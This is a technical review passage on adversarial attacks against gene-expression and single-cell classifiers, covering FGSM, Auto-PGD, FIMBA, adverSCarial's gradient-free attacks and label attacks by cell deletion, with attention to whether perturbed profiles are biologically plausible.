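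| | Original | Sign step | Sign step, clipped at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes at zero | 2,250 | 0 | 1,125 |
| Genes below zero | 0 | 1,125 | 0 |
| Genes above zero | 250 | 1,375 | 1,375 |
| L2 size of the change | – | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Without clipping, 1,125 genes have negative expression, which is impossible. Clipping removes the negative values, but the cell still has more than five times as many active genes as before. Clipping also weakens the attack by cancelling 1,125 of the 2,500 changes. If all the slopes are equally large, this reduces the predicted rise in the loss by 45%.

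The remaining changes to silent genes are too small to represent a whole molecule. A value of 0.1 corresponds to 0.105 molecules, which rounds to zero. A silent gene gains a whole molecule only if ε exceeds ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At ε = 0.1, rounding to whole counts restores every gene that had three molecules or fewer, and only the more active genes stay changed. An attack on raw counts faces the same rounding threshold as one on missed payments, but here the threshold applies to about 90% of the inputs.

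How easy it is to clip perturbed expression values correctly depends on the scaling. Min-max scaling maps zero expression to the same lowest value for every gene that is silent in at least one cell, so a single lower limit works. Z-scoring maps zero expression to a different negative value for each gene, so each gene needs its own limit.

Earlier studies of tissue samples have used such a limit. *Convolutional neural network models for cancer type prediction based on gene expression* (2019) tests its networks with random noise and resets any expression value that falls below 0 to 0.

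### FGSM and Auto-PGD in FIMBA

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024), in *FIMBA*, introduced the black-box attack of that name and compared it with FGSM, Auto-PGD and two other black-box methods. They used two datasets:

- The cancer data contain 18,673 profiles with about 2,880 genes each, and the task is to tell tumours from normal tissue. Most of the tumours come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA).
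- The COVID-19 data contain 50,000 lung cells with 2,000 genes each, from 19 people who died with the disease and seven controls. The task is to tell whether a cell came from a patient with COVID-19.

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi describe both datasets as single-cell data, but the cancer profiles come from whole tissue samples, and such profiles usually contain far fewer zeros. They scaled every value to between −1 and 1 and reshaped each profile into a rectangle for three image networks: a ResNet, a smaller convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT).

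FGSM and Auto-PGD both ran with ε = 0.5 and a step size of 0.3, which plain FGSM ignores. The table shows accuracy after each attack, along with a similarity score (SSIM) on which 1 means that the altered data match the original:

| Data | Attack | ResNet | CNN | ViT | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | FGSM | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.186 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Cancer | Auto-PGD | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.121 | 0.96–0.99 |
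| Cancer | ZOO | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Cancer | Pixel attack | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| COVID-19 | FGSM | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.33–0.43 |
| COVID-19 | Auto-PGD | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.323 | 0.68 |
| COVID-19 | ZOO | 0.916 | 0.782 | 0.889 | 0.998 |
| COVID-19 | Pixel attack | 0.986 | 0.902 | 0.968 | 0.998 |

The gradient attacks changed predictions, reducing accuracy to below 10% in nine of the twelve tests. ZOO and the pixel attack, which was designed to change very few inputs, barely worked. Both also left random forests and XGBoost with at least 97.3% accuracy. The near-perfect similarity scores of these two attacks mainly show that they changed very little.

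The labels probably remain correct in the COVID-19 experiment, because editing a cell's profile does not change which patient it came from. In the cancer data, a large enough change could turn a normal profile into one that really resembles a tumour's.

An ε of 0.5 is a large budget. It is a quarter of the range from −1 to 1, about eight times the usual image budget of 8/255 of the range. If a gene's logarithmic values run from 0 to 4, this budget can raise a silent gene's value from 0 to 1.0, which corresponds to 1.7 molecules. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi report no results for the gradient attacks at smaller budgets, so it is unclear whether these networks would also fail under changes that are hard to notice. They also report no comparison with random noise of the same size.

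### What the similarity score measures

SSIM, the structural similarity index, was designed to compare photographs. For two matching patches, it computes

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + k₁)(2c + k₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + k₁)(v₁ + v₂ + k₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the average values of the patches, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, and c is their covariance. The small constants k₁ and k₂ prevent division by zero. For values between −1 and 1, the usual choices are 0.0004 and 0.0036. Software normally computes the score for many small patches and averages the results.

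The score is very sensitive to changes in silent genes. In a patch where every gene is silent, all the values are −1 and the variance is zero. If FGSM with ε = 0.5 raises half of them to −0.5 and clipping holds the others at −1, the score falls to 0.05. With ε = 0.05, it falls only to 0.85. The low scores on the COVID-19 data may therefore reflect the size of the budget and the number of silent genes more than a general weakness of FGSM. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi instead attribute the difference between the datasets to the greater complexity of the COVID-19 data.

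The paper describes computing SSIM both on profiles treated as images and on Fourier spectra, which show how strongly the values fluctuate from one gene to the next, but it does not specify which version produced the scores in the comparison. A rough calculation suggests it was the spectra. If FGSM moved every gene by 0.5 in a direction unrelated to its expression, a score of 0.85 on the cancer profiles would require an original variance of about 0.7. The highest possible variance on this scale is 1, and a profile reaches it only if half of its genes are at each extreme.

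Either version suits gene data poorly because listing the same genes in a different order can change the score, even for the same cell and attack. SSIM also does not account for which genes normally rise together, so a high score does not show that a profile is biologically plausible. Counting the active genes before and after the attack would be a simpler check. Fievet and colleagues excluded blood cells with more than 2,500 active genes from one of their datasets during routine quality control. That dataset covers about 13,700 genes, so a sign step on all of them could push a typical cell far over the limit.

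FIMBA's attack avoids most of this problem. It finds the genes that most influence the model, looks for a similar profile that the model already misclassifies, and moves the chosen genes most of the way to that profile's values. A gene that is silent in both profiles therefore stays silent. Accuracy fell steeply once the attack changed more than about 400 genes. On the COVID-19 data, the attack's spectra scored 0.84 to 0.99 for the three networks. On the cancer data they scored about 0.90, below the 0.96 to 0.99 listed for Auto-PGD.

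### Why Auto-PGD left one network at 0.323

Auto-PGD is usually the stronger attack, but on the COVID-19 data it left the ViT with an accuracy of 0.323, compared with 0.001 under FGSM. One possible reason is the step size. With it set to 0.3, Auto-PGD's first step was probably 0.6ε instead of the published 2ε, while FGSM moved the full 0.5 in one step. A longer step can help when the gradient near the original profile is misleading. Croce and Hein found that Auto-PGD was weaker than plain PGD mainly on image models with this problem, and that a step of 2ε worked best on those models.

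This remains a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Four steps of 0.3 are enough to cross the whole perturbation budget, so the attack could have stopped short of the limit only if it ran for very few steps. The same settings also lowered the accuracy of the other two networks to 0.001 and 0.003.

Another possible explanation is that Auto-PGD fooled the ViT on nearly all the cells from COVID-19 patients and on almost none of the control cells. About 31.5% of the cells come from the controls, so a network that assigned every altered cell to the control group would have an accuracy of about 0.315. Reporting accuracy separately for each class would test this explanation, and repeating the attack with a first step of 1.0 would test the step-size hypothesis.

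### FGSM and PGD on single cells

In *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) used FGSM and PGD on networks that identify cell types. They began with a simulated dataset of 2,700 cells, 1,200 genes and nine cell types, on which their network was 98.2% accurate. Because no standard ε exists for such data, they looked for one that lowered accuracy noticeably without disrupting the data's structure. They judged the structure by eye on a UMAP plot, which places similar cells close together on a plane.

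With FGSM, values of ε between 1 and 1.2 met both conditions, while 3.2 visibly distorted the plot. Sadria and colleagues centred and scaled the expression values, so an ε of 1.2 probably shifts all 1,200 genes by 1.2 standard deviations at once, which is a large change.

A UMAP plot can easily miss expression profiles that no real cell could have. If FGSM moves all the cells of one type by the same pattern of signs, the distances between those cells do not change, even if every profile now contains negative expression values. The plot therefore shows how cells relate to each other, but it is little help in judging whether any one of them could exist.

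The attacks also worked on real data. PGD substantially lowered accuracy on cells from the developing mouse hippocampus. On a human brain dataset with 13,944 genes and 75 cell types, FGSM sharply reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for every type. To attack SingleCellNet, a published classifier based on a random forest, Sadria and colleagues first had to replace the forest with a support vector machine, so their result shows only that the modified version is vulnerable.

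They then retrained the networks on the 2,700 simulated cells and 2,700 altered copies, and accuracy under attack rose from as low as 30% to almost 100%. This large gain needs checking, because if the test used changes computed for the original network, a new attack on the retrained one could still succeed. Standard explanation methods also identified more of the genes known to distinguish the simulated cell types when applied to the retrained networks.

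### Genes that change together

Real differences between samples rarely look like a sign step. When laboratories process samples in separate batches, differences in equipment or handling can shift the measured expression of many genes together. The changes across samples are then approximately low-rank, meaning they combine a few shared patterns.

*Group-Structured Adversarial Training* (2021) tests whether training on such changes helps, using data from 800 TCGA patients with five types of cancer and 20,351 genes per patient. A network trained against low-rank changes matched an ordinary network's 84.33% accuracy on unaltered samples and resisted low-rank changes better than networks trained with FGSM or PGD. The test favours the method because it uses the kind of change the network was trained on, but it still shows that robustness to sign steps need not carry over to batch effects, which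 laboratories are much more likely to encounter than an attacker.

An attack can also learn which genes to change together. In *Cellular State Transformations Using Deep Learning for Precision Medicine Applications*, Targonski, Bender and colleagues (2020) trained a generator to alter tissue profiles so that a classifier assigns them to a chosen tissue. The training penalised large changes and rewarded profiles that resembled real samples of that tissue. After each change, the method clipped the values to the scaled data's range of 0 to 1.

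The generator succeeded on at least 99.8% of profiles for every tissue tested, using between 36 and 4,386 genes. When it altered a patient's kidney tumour profile to resemble healthy tissue, most genes hardly changed, whereas a sign step would have moved nearly all of them. The altered profiles also clustered with real samples of the target tissue. A classifier that assigns them to that tissue may therefore be correct, so the success rate does not measure the classifier's errors. Targonski and colleagues wanted to find genes that distinguish tissues, so a meaningful change was more useful to them than a small one.

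### Changing selected genes with adverSCarial

The adverSCarial package of Fievet and colleagues works with classifiers that provide no gradient. It alters a whole cluster of cells at once and checks whether the cluster's label changes. One attack searches for a single gene that is enough to change the label. Another changes as many genes as possible without changing the label, which reveals the few genes the classifier depends on.

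One study tested five classifiers on blood cells. Switching on one gene, ICAM1, made the marker-based classifier scType label naive B cells as endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. To switch a gene on, the attack sets it to the 99th percentile of its observed values, so the new value is plausible on its own. No single-gene change made the random forest misclassify cells. The neural network withstood single-gene changes within the observed range but failed in about 200,000 cases when the attack used implausibly large positive or negative values, which a simple range check would catch.

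A third attack, cluster-based gradient descent (CGD), does use a gradient, which it estimates by changing one gene and measuring the effect on the classifier's scores. To raise a gene with value x, it replaces x with (1 + α)x + ε. Here α is a multiplier, not the step size of PGD, and ε is the amount added to one gene, not a perturbation budget. With both set to 0.5, a gene at 2 rises to 3.5 and a silent gene rises to 0.5.

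Larger changes per gene meant fewer genes:

| α and ε | Average number of genes changed to fool the neural network | Approximate running time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,297 | 3 hours |
| 10 | 42 | 7 minutes |

The attack with 42 genes is not necessarily less conspicuous. Many pipelines scale each cell to a total of 10,000 counts before taking the logarithm, so no value can exceed about 9.2. If the attack runs on such values, an ε of 10 raises even a silent gene above that maximum. A step in the other direction can give a silent gene a negative value.

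In the formula, multiplication leaves a silent gene silent, while adding ε makes it active. Fievet and colleagues found that addition alone could fool all four classifiers they tested with CGD. Multiplication alone could not fool the neural network or the random forest when they limited the attack to 500 genes. This suggests that filling in zeros accounts for much of the attack's strength against these two models. If so, forcing an attack to keep silent genes silent would make its profiles more realistic but lower its success rate. Running PGD with a mask that freezes every silent gene would test this directly on the neural network.

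### Labels that depend on other cells

Many tools adjust a cell's label to agree with similar cells, which can correct isolated errors and might also undo a successful FGSM attack on a single cell. But the adjustment also makes the label vulnerable to changes in other cells. In *CohortHijack* (August 2026), Vashagh and Vashagh changed cell labels by deleting other cells from the dataset, without altering the target cell or the model.

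In Vashagh and Vashagh's strongest test, on the Paul15 dataset, a search for the most damaging deletions changed the labels of 24.3% of the target cells classified by a linear support vector machine. Half of the successful attacks removed no more than 0.64% of the other cells. On average, fewer than 0.4% of the remaining cells they checked changed label. They deliberately chose target cells that were correctly labelled with relatively low confidence, so the average cell is probably safer. When they switched off the adjustment, no labels changed.

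They found the same weakness in CellTypist, a published tool that labels cells by a vote within clusters of similar cells. Among 30 cells whose own label disagreed with the vote, deleting the nearest 1% of cells changed the final label of 46.7%, compared with 26.7% for random deletions. Among 30 cells whose own label agreed with the vote, the figures were 3.3% and 4.0%.

All these attacks leave the target cell's perturbation at zero, so an FGSM or PGD test of the underlying classifier would not detect the problem at any ε. A laboratory that uses such a labelling tool also needs to test how the labels change when other cells are missing.
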